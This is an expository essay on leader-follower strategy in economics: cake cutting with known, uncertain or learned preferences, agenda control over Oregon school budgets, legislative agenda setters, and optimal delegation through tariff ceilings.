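Let the cake be the interval [0, 1]. Each person has a density that describes how much they value each part of the cake, and a piece is worth the area under the density over that piece. The whole cake is worth 1 to each of them. Suppose the cutter values all parts equally, so a piece is worth its length to her. The chooser has density 2x, so he prefers the right end, and the piece from 0 to t is worth t² to him. Each person's midpoint is the point where a cut makes two pieces they value equally. The cutter's midpoint is 0.5, and the chooser's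 is √(1/2), about 0.707.

The cutter's safe cut is at her own midpoint. It gives her half by her own measure whichever piece the chooser takes, and no other cut guarantees her as much. In this example, the chooser takes the right piece, which is worth 0.75 to him.

A cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can do better. If she cuts at a point t below 0.707, he prefers the right piece and she keeps t. At 0.70, for instance, the right piece is worth 0.51 to him, so he takes it and she keeps 0.70. If she cuts beyond 0.707, he takes the left piece and she keeps only 1 − t. Her payoff therefore rises as the cut approaches 0.707 from the left, then drops to 0.293 just past that point.

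At exactly 0.707 the chooser is indifferent, and the cutter gets 0.707 or 0.293 depending on which piece he takes. As in the ultimatum game, she can get as close to 0.707 as she likes by giving up a sliver, so her Stackelberg value is 0.707 under both the optimistic and pessimistic conventions. The Stackelberg cut is at the chooser's midpoint.

Both cuts are fair in the common sense of being envy-free, meaning that neither person would rather have the other's piece. A division is efficient if no other division makes one person better off and the other no worse off. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) shows that when each person gets a single interval, the envy-free and efficient divisions are those with a cut between the two midpoints, where the person with the lower midpoint gets the left piece. The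 safe cut is at one end of this range and gives the cutter 0.5 and the chooser 0.75. The Stackelberg cut is at the other end and gives the cutter 0.707 and the chooser 0.5.

Which role is better therefore depends on what the cutter knows. If the person with density 2x were the cutter and knew the other's tastes, he would cut just to the right of 0.5 and keep a piece worth almost 0.75 to him. Nicolò and Yu (2006), in *Strategic Divide and Choose*, make the general point that when tastes are known, the cutter gets her favourite among the envy-free and efficient divisions, so the chooser envies her role. If neither person knows anything about the other and both would cut safely, each would rather choose.

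A referee could try to remove this advantage by asking both people for their midpoints and cutting halfway between them, at about 0.604 in the example. But if the person with uniform tastes claims a midpoint of 0.70, the referee cuts at about 0.704 and she gains 0.1. Bhattacharya and Khare prove that once three different midpoints are possible, no rule always produces an envy-free and efficient division while also making it best for both people to answer honestly.

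### Cutting with only a guess about the chooser

Most cutters know something about the chooser but not everything. Suppose the cutter with uniform tastes knows that the chooser prefers the right end, and thinks his midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If she cuts at t, the chance that his midpoint lies further right is 2(1 − t). In that case she keeps t, and otherwise she keeps 1 − t. Her average payoff is

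2(1 − t)t + (2t − 1)(1 − t) = (1 − t)(4t − 1),

which is largest at t = 5/8, where it equals 0.5625. If she could see his midpoint before cutting, she would average 0.75. So rough knowledge gives her only a quarter of the gain that exact knowledge would. If she thought his midpoint equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, she could do no better than the safe cut.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser study this problem when there are several goods to divide. If the cutter knows the chooser's tastes, she ranks the goods by the ratio of her value to his and puts just enough of the low-ratio goods in one pile to make him take it. She usually has to split only one good. If she is uncertain about his tastes, splitting several is often better for her. In their illustration, a cutter who likes the filling of a cake and suspects that the chooser likes the icing and the cherry might put all of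 the filling, 59 per cent of the icing and 31 per cent of the cherry in the pile she wants. Spreading the goods makes the chooser's value for that pile vary less, so he is less likely to take it.

They also find that when both people's values come from the same distribution and uncertainty is substantial, the chooser does better with few goods and the cutter does better with many. The result for few goods agrees with *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022), which finds that a risk-neutral partner who is unsure of the other's valuation never prefers to be the one who divides. A shootout over one company has only two things to divide, the company and money.

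### Learning the chooser's tastes by cutting

A cutter who divides many cakes with the same person can learn the chooser's midpoint. Delgosha and Gohari (2012), in *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake*, studied repeated divisions, including the case of a cutter who can spy on the chooser beforehand. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, worked out how much the cutter can gain when she can learn only from his choices. In each of T rounds, the cutter cuts an identical cake once, and the chooser sees the cut and takes a piece.

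Suppose first that the chooser always takes the piece he likes better. The cutter then learns from each choice which side of the cut his midpoint is on. If she always cuts in the middle of the remaining range, she halves it every round. With the tastes from the example, the first six rounds go like this.

| Round | Cut | Chooser takes | Cutter keeps | Chooser's midpoint lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
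| 1 | 0.5 | right | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | left | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | right | 0.625 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.688 | right | 0.688 | 0.688 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.719 | left | 0.281 | 0.688 and 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.703 | right | 0.703 | 0.703 and 0.719 |

The cutter averages about 0.51 over these six rounds, only slightly more than the safe cut would have given her. But from now on she can cut at 0.703 and keep 0.703 in every round.

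Brânzei and colleagues measure her performance by her Stackelberg regret, which is the total over all rounds of her Stackelberg value minus what she got. In this example it is about 1.2 after six rounds. Against this kind of chooser she can keep her regret over T rounds to the order of log T. She needs about log₂ T rounds to locate the midpoint to within 1/T. She loses less than one cake in each of those rounds and very little after that. The search takes about ten steps for a thousand rounds and about twenty for a million.

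A chooser who looks further ahead can exploit this search. Suppose he behaves as if his midpoint were 0.6. The cutter will settle just to the left of 0.6, and in every later round he will take a right piece worth about 0.64 to him, instead of the 0.5 or so he would get by choosing honestly. He does worse than an honest chooser only in the few search rounds when she cuts between 0.6 and 0.707.

The cutter can counter lies by repeating her cuts, so that the chooser loses more by lying. In the strategy of Brânzei and colleagues, she divides the current range into six parts of equal value to her, cuts many times at each of the five points between them, and treats his majority choice at each point as his answer. She then keeps the three parts around the place where his answers switch from right to left, and repeats the process on that range. Each time she cuts at 0.65 and he takes the left piece,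 he gives up about 0.155, so a chooser who isn't willing to lose much in total cannot keep lying this way.

However, the chooser still loses little by lying about cuts close to his midpoint. If the cutter cuts at 0.70 and he takes the left piece, he loses only 0.02, but she gets 0.30 instead of 0.70. Her regret therefore depends on how much he is prepared to lose. Define his regret as the total he gives up by not taking his better piece, and suppose that over T rounds it is at most of the order of T^α for some α between 0 and 1. If the cutter knows α, she can keep her own regret to about T^((1+α)/2), ignoring logarithms, and no strategy does better in general. With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the chooser gives up the value of about 1,000 cakes and makes the cutter lose the value of about 32,000.

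If she does not know α, she can still guarantee regret of order T/log T, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. Any strategy that guarantees regret of order T^c, with c < 1, against choosers with one budget will lose a constant amount per round to some chooser with a larger budget.

### Holding the average near one half

The chooser can also give up taking his preferred piece in order to stop the cutter from gaining. If he alternated between left and right, she would predict his choice and cut at the far right whenever he was due to take the right piece, leaving him nothing in those rounds. Instead he mentally divides the cake into √T intervals that he values equally, and alternates between left and right separately for the cuts in each interval. From two successive cuts in the same interval, he gets one left piece and one right piece. Because the cuts are close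 together, his two pieces are together worth about one whole cake to him, and her two are worth about one whole cake to her. Brânzei and colleagues prove that, however she cuts, his average is at least 1/2 − 1/√T and hers is at most 1/2 plus a constant times 1/√T.

This defence hurts the cutter without helping the chooser, who also gets about half when the cutter exploits him. The argument for it is equitability, meaning that both people should be equally happy with what they get. By that standard, 0.5 each is better than 0.707 for the cutter and 0.5 for the chooser. But it is a poor outcome by most other standards, since a cut at 0.6 in every round, with honest choices, would give the cutter 0.6 and the chooser 0.64. The defence is probably more useful as a threat by a chooser who wants a more generous cut than the Stackelberg one.

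The cutter can enforce the same averages from her side. The safe cut would secure her own half, but it might leave the chooser with 0.75. To hold him to a half without knowing his tastes, she tracks the average payoff that each of an infinite list of possible choosers would have earned so far, and places each cut to push all these averages down towards one half. The method adapts a theorem of David Blackwell from 1956 on games with many payoffs at once. The guarantee is extremely weak in practice. If the chooser's density never exceeds 2, the proven bound on his average payoff after t rounds is 1/2 + 21/ln(2t/5), which falls below 1, the value of the whole cake, only after about 4 × 10¹⁸ rounds. The actual averages may converge much sooner. The chooser's defence is much more practical, since he is within 0.01 of one half after 10,000 rounds.

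### More than one cut

The cutter's Stackelberg value may rise if she can make more than one cut and sort the slices into two pieces. Suppose she values the cake uniformly, and the chooser gets half his value from the middle three-eighths and a quarter from each end. His midpoint is 0.5, so with one cut she cannot get more than half. With two cuts she can offer him the middle, which is worth half the cake to him, and keep both ends, which are worth 5/8 to her. The second cut does not always help. When the chooser's density is 2x, he values the right end most, so a single cut at 0.707 already gives him half his value in the shortest possible piece.

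*Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) studies how well the cutter can learn to use the extra cuts. With two cuts, each position of the left cut has a matching right cut that makes the slice between them worth exactly half to the chooser, and the cutter wants the best of these pairs. She tries N evenly spaced positions for the left cut and finds the partner of each by binary search. She then settles on the best pair, adjusted slightly in the chooser's favour so that he takes the piece she wants to give away. The search takes about N rounds, ignoring logarithms, and because of the gaps between the positions she loses about 1/N in every round after that, or about T/N over T rounds. The total loss is smallest when N is about √T, so her regret is also about √T.

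This table compares the cutter's regret in the two games, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the last row.

| Chooser | One cut (Brânzei and colleagues) | Two cuts (Brânzei and Phillips) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better piece | log T | √T |
| Has regret up to T^α, and the cutter knows α | T^((1+α)/2) | T^((2+α)/3) |
| Has regret up to T^α, and the cutter does not know α | T/log T | T/log T |

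Against a chooser who always takes the piece he prefers, the cutter's regret is still about √T with three or more cuts, as long as the number of cuts is fixed. If she may divide the cake in any way, her regret is at least of order T/(log T)². She learns only which of the two pieces he took in each round, which is one bit, and his tastes can vary on ever finer scales. Brânzei and Phillips prove this with a cake that contains an endless series of ever narrower strips, in each of which the chooser likes one half three times as much as the other. The cutter can do well only by learning which half he prefers in strip after strip. So a cutter with a limited number of rounds may do better with simple cuts, even though complicated ones would be worth more to somebody who already knew the chooser's tastes.

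### Do people cut strategically?

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, tested this at the University of Essex with 136 participants, mostly undergraduates. Each participant cut a cake worth 120 points, and a computer program always took the piece it valued more. The participants did not know their opponent was a program. They could see which parts of the cake they themselves wanted, and the screen suggested the safe cut, which guaranteed 60 points, but warned that other cuts might give more or less. They played seven rounds with the same cake and the same opponent. They had to guess what the opponent wanted in the first five rounds but could see it in the last two. They were paid 10 pence a point for two rounds drawn at random from the whole experiment.

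At least half of the participants scored more than 5 points away from the safe 60 in the first round, before they could have learned anything. The average score was 68 points in the first round, 82 in the fifth and 89 in the seventh. So people do try to exploit the chooser, and they improve with practice, but they fell far short of the best possible result. The program valued mainly the right end of the cake, where the participants wanted nothing, and it valued the two sides of position 480 (out of 600) equally. Everything the participants wanted lay to the left of 430, so any cut between 430 and 479 would have earned them all 120 points. Even in the last round, with the program's tastes on the screen, they collected on average only about half of the 60 points available above the safe cut.

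Participants could have avoided many of their mistakes without knowing how the program valued the cake. If the program took the right piece after one cut, cutting further to the left in a later round was certain to leave the participant with a smaller piece, yet people often did this. Only 61 per cent of the cuts after the first round avoided such errors, and only 24 per cent of participants avoided them throughout. The program never lied, and the valuations made successful manipulation unusually rewarding. A human chooser who bluffed would presumably have been harder to exploit.

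### Announcing a picking order

Two people can also divide items that cannot be cut, by taking turns to pick. The leader can commit to a ranking of the items and to taking the highest-ranked one left on each of her turns. *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh, 2017) gives an example with four items, a, b, c and d, in which the leader picks first and third. She prefers them in the order a, d, c, b, and the follower in the order a, b, d, c.

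Any ranking she announces gives the follower a menu of pairs of items. Suppose she announces her true ranking. She takes a first. If the follower then takes b, she takes d, leaving him c. If he takes d instead, she takes c, leaving him b. His menu is therefore {b, c} or {b, d}. He chooses {b, d}, so she ends up with a and c.

Now suppose she announces a, b, d, c, moving up b, which she doesn't want. She takes a first. If the follower then takes d, she will take b and leave him with c. If he takes b, she will take d, and he again gets c. He therefore has a choice between {b, c} and {c, d}. He chooses {b, c}, and she gets a and d, her two favourite items. As with the cake, she cannot offer only the pair she wants him to take, but she can choose the alternative.

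The false ranking works only if she is bound by it. If the follower ignored it and took d, she would rather take c than b, and a follower who expected this would take d.

Finding the best ranking to announce takes some calculation, since ten items can be ranked in more than three million ways. Aziz and colleagues give a method that stays fast for long lists when the follower assigns only a few different values to the items. They assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and ties are common in this case because many items have the same value to him.

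## School budgets in Oregon: voters accept a proposal or fall back on a fixed sum

In American school finance, a school official proposes a budget for the coming year, and the district's residents vote on it. If they vote no, the district gets the reversion budget, which is often a sum that the law sets in advance. Unlike a cake cutter, who determines both of the chooser's options, the official then controls only one. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much money an official can get from voters in this way. The official benefits from agenda control, meaning that he alone decides what goes on the ballot, so the voters cannot hold out for a proposal they like better.

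Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official who proposes the budget wants the largest one that will pass. A school superintendent may believe that more schooling is good for the town, or may enjoy running a large agency, and both motives lead to much the same proposal. The official is the leader, the voters are the followers, the proposal is the only item on the menu, and the fixed sum that applies if the proposal fails (the reversion) is the outside option.

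### The largest budget that passes

Suppose each voter has an ideal budget and loses one unit for every unit by which the actual budget differs from it, in either direction. Let the reversion be r and the proposal a larger sum b. A voter whose ideal lies exactly halfway between them, at (r + b)/2, is indifferent. Voters who want more than that vote yes and voters who want less vote no. If indifferent voters also vote yes, the proposal passes when at least half the voters have an ideal of (r + b)/2 or more, which means when the median voter does. If the median voter's ideal is m, the condition is (r + b)/2 ≤ m, so the largest budget that passes is

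b = 2m − r.

Suppose the median voter's preferred budget, m, is 100. The reversion is the fixed sum that applies if voters reject the official's proposal. With a reversion of 60, the official can pass a budget of 140, because the median voter dislikes 140 and 60 equally. With a reversion of 0, he can pass 200. With a reversion of 100, the median voter would reject any increase.

Each dollar the law takes off the reversion adds a dollar to the budget. A worse outside option helps the leader because the follower will accept more to avoid it. Here, the median voter loses 40 if the reversion is 60 and 100 if it is 0. Romer and Rosenthal point out the odd consequence that most voters may be better off when the official can levy some tax without their consent than when he needs it for every dollar.

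The usual theory at the time instead predicted that if rival candidates could each offer a budget, the median voter would get exactly what she wanted, because any proposal other than 100 would lose to one closer to 100. The reversion would then have no effect on spending, so checking whether it does is a way to test the two theories against each other. Agenda control depends on the absence of competing proposals, even from the official. By the same logic, *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) predicts that an official who may put two budgets on the ballot at once should put up only one, since a smaller second budget would draw votes away from the larger one.

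The reversion has this effect even when voters' losses are not symmetric. Romer and Rosenthal prove that if each voter's satisfaction rises up to an ideal budget and falls after it, lowering a reversion that is already below the median ideal never lowers the approved budget. But the median voter may no longer be decisive. Suppose three voters want 80, 100 and 120 and, given the reversion, would accept at most 170, 150 and 180 respectively. The largest budget that can pass is then 170, with the votes of the first and third, so the voter who wants the smallest budget is decisive.

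They also applied the model outside schools. A highway department that wants to replace a bridge can get more money the worse the old bridge is, although the old bridge's condition should not affect the best size for the new one. In 1976 Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, which would have made agencies justify their programs from nothing every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could raise spending, because if a busy committee would not let a program die, the agency running it could use the threat of zero funding to get a larger budget.

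### The 1916 rule and its effect on spending

Oregon had an unusually convenient rule for testing the theory. A school district could levy a certain amount without a vote, roughly a base tied to its 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent a year. By 1971 this amount was about 25 times the base. Some districts had a comfortable sum to fall back on because they had spent a lot in 1916, while many had little or nothing. These differences therefore had little to do with what schools cost in 1971, and no official could change them.

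Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on school budgets for 1971–72. The average first proposal was $957 per student, and the average local reversion, the sum available if voters accepted no proposal, was $258. After controlling for income, the tax cost of each extra dollar per student and the number of children per family, they estimated that districts with a reversion just below $211 per student proposed 14.3 per cent more than districts just above it. They interpret $211 as the least that keeps the schools open, so below that level a no vote closes the schools and the size of the shortfall makes little difference. They also report that, in two other 1982 papers, equations that included the reversion explained spending significantly better than the standard median-voter equations.

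Above the threshold, however, proposals rise with the reversion in the estimates, contrary to the simple formula. Doubling the reversion raises them by about 14 per cent, which cancels the effect of the threshold. This may be because districts with a high base in 1916 had always cared more about schools, in ways that income and family size do not capture. The Oregon figures for 1971 are therefore decent evidence that the threat of closure raises budgets, but poor evidence for a dollar-for-dollar effect.

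A later change in the law provided a better test than the comparison of districts in 1971, because a district's old habits cannot explain a shift that came with the new law. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon gave its districts a "safety net", a reversion at least equal to the previous year's spending in dollars. If last year's budget was 140 and the median voter wants 100, the model implies that no increase can pass. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. In the 1990s Oregon's voters limited property taxes and the amount that could go to schools, which, according to the University of Oregon, left the state to pay for most schooling.

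The 1971 data also suggest that voters' beliefs about the reversion matter more than the reversion itself. Districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid, which they would have kept after a no vote. Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Each dollar of aid led to a dollar of extra spending and no cut in local taxes. The official could therefore spend the aid on top of whatever voters approved. He also benefited because voters thought a no vote would leave the schools poorer than it would. If voters had known about the aid, nearly every district would have been above the threshold.

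### Uncertain turnout and second votes

Voters rejected 42 of the 111 first proposals. An official who knew exactly who would vote and what they wanted would never lose, and every budget would pass with barely half the votes. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the model to an official who is unsure about turnout and may hold several elections.

To see how uncertainty changes the formula, suppose the median ideal budget among those who vote is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 16. The official can make only one proposal and wants to maximize the expected budget.

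| Reversion | Largest budget that passes if the median is known | Best proposal if turnout is uncertain | Chance of passing | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 | 90% | 143 |
| 60 | 140 | 124 | 70% | 104 |
| 80 | 120 | 120 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 124 | 23% | 105 |

If the reversion is 0, defeat would be a disaster for the official too, so he asks for much less than 200. If it is 100, he has little to lose, so he gambles on a favourable turnout. As the reversion rises, the proposal first falls and then rises. This pattern is one reason the upward slope above $211 in Oregon doesn't refute the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

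Oregon allowed up to eight votes a year. Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 theory implies that an official should plan a declining series of proposals, starting high in case the first turnout is friendly. Of the 42 officials who lost the first vote in 1971, 25 won the second, 13 the third and 4 the fourth. But sixteen of them put the same budget to the voters again, three raised it slightly, and only ten cut it by more than 2 per cent. The average proposal fell only from $985 to $973.

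Ladha and colleagues suspect that the voters changed instead. Turnout rose in later votes. In a Michigan district where a budget failed once and then passed unaltered, a survey found that more women with school-age children voted the second time. In some Oregon districts the number of no votes fell even though more people voted, perhaps because the schools were closer to shutting. A few districts closed their schools for months.

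These models assume that voters do not reject one budget in the hope of a better one. If they do, a second chance to propose a budget may hurt the official. The Coase conjecture describes the same problem in markets, where a seller who cannot commit to a high price ends up charging patient buyers little more than the least eager of them would pay. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that a proposer can sometimes avoid this problem.

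Suppose the reversion is 0, the official wants 200, and a single person with a veto has an ideal budget of either 80 or 140, but the official doesn't know which. Someone who wants 80 would accept up to 160, while someone who wants 140 would accept 200 if no lower offer were coming, but would rather have 160. If the official starts at 200 and comes down to 160 after a refusal, a patient person who wants 140 will wait for the 160, so the official gets about 160 in either case.

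If he first proposes slightly less than 80, a person who wants 80 accepts at once. A person who wants 140 refuses, because 200 is a little closer to 140 than the offer is. After a refusal, the official knows whom he is facing and has no reason to go below 200. If the chance of facing the person who wants 140 is 80 per cent, he averages about 176. Ali and colleagues call this strategy leapfrogging, and it averages more than 160 whenever that chance is above two-thirds. It would not work in an ordinary market, because no buyer refuses a price for being too low. The game can also have other equilibria, in which the official starts high and concedes step by step, and he may then do worse than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

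### Larger majorities

Many American school districts need more than a simple majority of votes to borrow for buildings. If a proposal needs two-thirds, the decisive voter is the one a third of the way up when voters are ranked from the smallest preferred budget to the largest. If she wants 85 and the reversion is 60, the official can pass at most 110, compared with 140 under simple majority.

*How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025) studies 7,511 bond elections in eight states between 1995 and 2017, treating districts as agenda setters of this kind. About 73 per cent passed, and the average yes vote was 60 per cent, so officials seem to leave themselves some margin. Voters preferred extra classroom space, while districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. In 2000 California lowered the required majority from two-thirds to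 55 per cent. In a simulation without that change, California's districts would have invested substantially less and test scores would have grown 19 per cent less, while house prices would have grown about as much as they did. The official's power therefore does not always harm residents, since a tighter limit on it would have reduced investments that helped students in this case.

Requiring a larger majority may even help an official who can make repeated proposals. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) argues that this can leave him fewer revised proposals that voters would find credible, which in effect commits him to his first.

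### Voters who refuse a small gain

The formula leaves the median voter indifferent between voting yes and no, and if the official asks for 139 instead of 140, the voter gains 1 by voting yes. Experiments on the ultimatum game suggest that people often refuse offers of such small gains. Osborne reports similar results from an experiment with much more money, so the small sums at stake may not explain the refusals in Cologne that the first section described.

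One explanation for refused offers is that people dislike unequal shares. Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share x of a sum of 1, and both get nothing if she refuses. Her payoff from accepting is x − β(1 − 2x), where β measures how much she minds getting less than the proposer. She accepts if x is at least β/(1 + 2β), which is 0 if β = 0 and one-third if β = 1. Suppose a quarter of responders have β = 1 and the rest have β = 0. A proposer who offers one-third is never refused and keeps two-thirds. One who offers almost nothing is accepted three times out of four and averages nearly 0.75. He therefore makes the low offer, and a quarter of responders refuse it. If half of them had β = 1, he would offer one-third and nobody would refuse.

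People may also refuse low offers out of habit, because in daily life they deal with each other repeatedly and benefit from a reputation for refusing such offers. Osborne finds the evidence broadly consistent with both explanations. The habit is less useful in a referendum, since nobody builds a reputation in a secret ballot. But a voter who votes no out of spite risks little, because a single vote rarely decides the result.

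Refusals of this kind would lower the official's budget, but each dollar cut from the reversion would still raise it by a dollar. If the median voter insists on gaining at least g, the largest budget that passes is 2m − r − g. With g = 20, the official gets 180 instead of 200 when the reversion is 0, and 120 instead of 140 when it is 60.

A small group of followers can also bargain with the leader. In experiments by Eavey and Miller (*Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, 1983), a player who controlled the agenda had to negotiate with the voting body and could not impose a favourite option on it. Miller and Moe (*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*) argue theoretically that a budget-maximizing agency need not produce too much once the legislature bargains with it. Something similar may happen in small school districts, where residents can presumably complain to the superintendent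 before the budget goes to a vote. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State for 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

### Agenda setters in a legislature

A committee chair in a legislature can often propose again after winning, with the bill that has just passed as the new fallback. Proposing again doesn't help if the only issue is the size of a budget. An official who has moved the budget from 60 to 140 can't raise it further, because the fallback is now 140, which is above the median voter's ideal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the result changes completely when there are more issues. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), has an example with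 four policies, three voters and an agenda setter who doesn't vote.

| Player | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

The current policy is z, there are three rounds, and the winner of each vote becomes the fallback for the next. In the last round the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that would win. If the fallback is z, only y can beat it. If it is y, she proposes x, and if it is x, she proposes w.

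In the second round, if the fallback is y, the setter proposes x. A yes ultimately leads to w and a no to x, so voters 1 and 3, who prefer w, vote yes. If the fallback is still z, she proposes y. A yes ultimately leads to x and a no to y, so voters 1 and 2, who prefer x, vote yes. In the first round, she proposes y in place of z, and the voters know that a yes will lead to w and a no to x. Voters 1 and 3 vote yes, and the setter gets w, her favourite, even though every voter looked ahead correctly and all three prefer z to w.

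The setter in this game cannot commit to her later proposals. Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. This condition almost always holds when policy has three or more independent dimensions, and it usually fails with one or two. It also holds whenever she can attach payments or local projects to a bill, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. The result depends on the deadline, because the setter has much less power in related models where proposals can continue forever.

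The theorem assumes that voters cannot bind themselves to each other. Any two of the three could have kept z by agreeing to vote everything down, and real committees do make deals. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which members traded votes in favour of early proposals even when a chair manipulated the order. Members punished such chairs only weakly, because chairs repaid support more often than ordinary members did.

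## Tariff ceilings: an informed follower chooses within limits

When a country joins the World Trade Organization (WTO), its government promises a maximum tariff on most kinds of import and may charge any rate up to that maximum. WTO members call the promise a binding and the maximum a bound rate. A government knows better than its trading partners how hard its own industries are lobbying, and they may all gain from letting it use this knowledge to set its tariffs instead of agreeing on exact rates.

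The Oregon official wrote a single proposal for voters to accept or reject. A leader who needs the follower's knowledge has to leave the follower a real choice, and if the leader cannot pay for good choices, its only tool is to rule some options out. Economists call this the delegation problem, and they call the options that remain a delegation set. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 economics prize, first analysed it in the late 1970s. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, point out that payments are often unavailable. The law may stop a regulator from paying the firm it regulates, and WTO rules do not require governments to pay each other. (The British electricity regulator in the next section can use payments.)

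### The best ceiling in the standard example

Only the follower sees the state of the world, a number θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The leader wants the action y to equal θ and loses (y − θ)². The follower wants y to equal θ + b, where b > 0 is its bias, and loses (y − θ − b)².

Suppose b is 0.25. If the leader allows every action, the follower chooses θ + 0.25, and the leader always loses 0.25², or 0.0625. If the leader allows only one action, the best one to allow is 0.5, and the leader loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. The leader therefore does better by allowing every action than by allowing only one.

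Now let the leader allow every action up to a ceiling c. The follower takes θ + b when that is below c, and takes c otherwise. The leader's expected loss is

b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ = b²(c − b) + (1 − c)³/3 + b³/3,

where the integral runs from c − b to 1. The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With this ceiling the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.042 when b is 0.25.

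| Bias b | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling | Loss with full freedom | Loss with one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The leader lowers the ceiling as the follower's bias grows, and at a bias of 0.5 delegation is useless to the leader. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule that the ceiling is the action the leader would choose if it knew only that the ceiling binds. With a bias of 0.25, the ceiling is 0.75. It binds when θ is at least 0.5, and the average of θ over those states is 0.75. The follower also gains, with an expected loss of 0.042 compared with 0.146 if the leader imposed 0.5.

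### Why the best menu often has no gaps

The leader could also remove actions from the middle of the range. Suppose it bans everything between 0.4 and 0.6 in the example. A follower who wants 0.45 takes 0.4, which is better for the leader, but one who wants 0.55 takes 0.6, which is worse. Over the affected states, the action still exceeds the leader's favourite by 0.25 on average, but the excess varies between 0.15 and 0.35. Because the leader's loss is the square of the excess, this variation raises its average loss in those states from 0.0625 to 0.0658.

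This argument depends on the two groups of states being equally likely. If the follower is much more likely to want 0.45 than 0.55, the gap lowers the average excess and may be worth the extra variation. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out exactly when a leader with squared losses should offer an interval, and Amador and Bagwell restate the result in *Supplement to “The Theory of Optimal Delegation”* (2013). Label each state by the action s that the follower most wants in it, and let F(s) be the probability that the follower wants s or less. Then define

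T(s) = F(s) × (s − L(s)) and S(s) = (1 − F(s)) × (s − H(s)),

where L(s) is the leader's average favourite action over the states in which the follower wants s or less, and H(s) is the same average over the states in which the follower wants s or more. A menu with a floor and a ceiling, both inside the range of actions the follower might want, is best if and only if:

- S is zero at the ceiling and never negative above it;
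- T is zero at the floor and never positive below it;
- T is convex between the floor and the ceiling.

If S were negative somewhere above the ceiling, the leader could gain by adding a higher action to the menu. The condition on T below the floor rules out a similar gain from adding a lower one, and convexity ensures that the leader cannot gain by leaving a gap in the menu. In the standard example, T(s) is (s² − b²)/2, which is convex and never negative, so the leader needs no floor. S(s) is (1 + b − s)(s − 1 + b)/2, which is zero at 1 − b, the ceiling found above.

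With a constant bias, convexity means the probability density of the states must not fall too steeply. If the bias b is 0.25, the density may not shrink by more than a factor of about 2.7 over any stretch of length 0.25. When the bias is smaller, intervals remain best even if the density falls more steeply, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that intervals are best when the two players' preferences are close enough.

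Ceilings can also work when the follower chooses more than a single number. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study an organisation whose purchasing division knows how useful a good is but is too willing to spend. The division offers the supplier a menu of prices and quantities. Under some assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation only has to set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer any menu within those limits.

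### Menus with gaps

Gaps in the menu become useful when few states are possible. Suppose θ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, each with probability one third, and the bias is still 0.25. The best ceiling is 1, and the leader loses 0.042 on average. But if the leader offers only the actions 0, 0.5 and 1, the follower's choice matches the state and the leader loses nothing. (In state 0 the follower is indifferent between 0 and 0.5, and the leader can break the tie by offering 0.01 instead of 0.) *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) works out the best menus for any finite number of equally spaced states. Its example is a jury that would rather reach some verdict than none, and might compromise on a lesser charge when it is unsure about a serious one. The judge tells the jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence,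 which removes the compromise from the menu.

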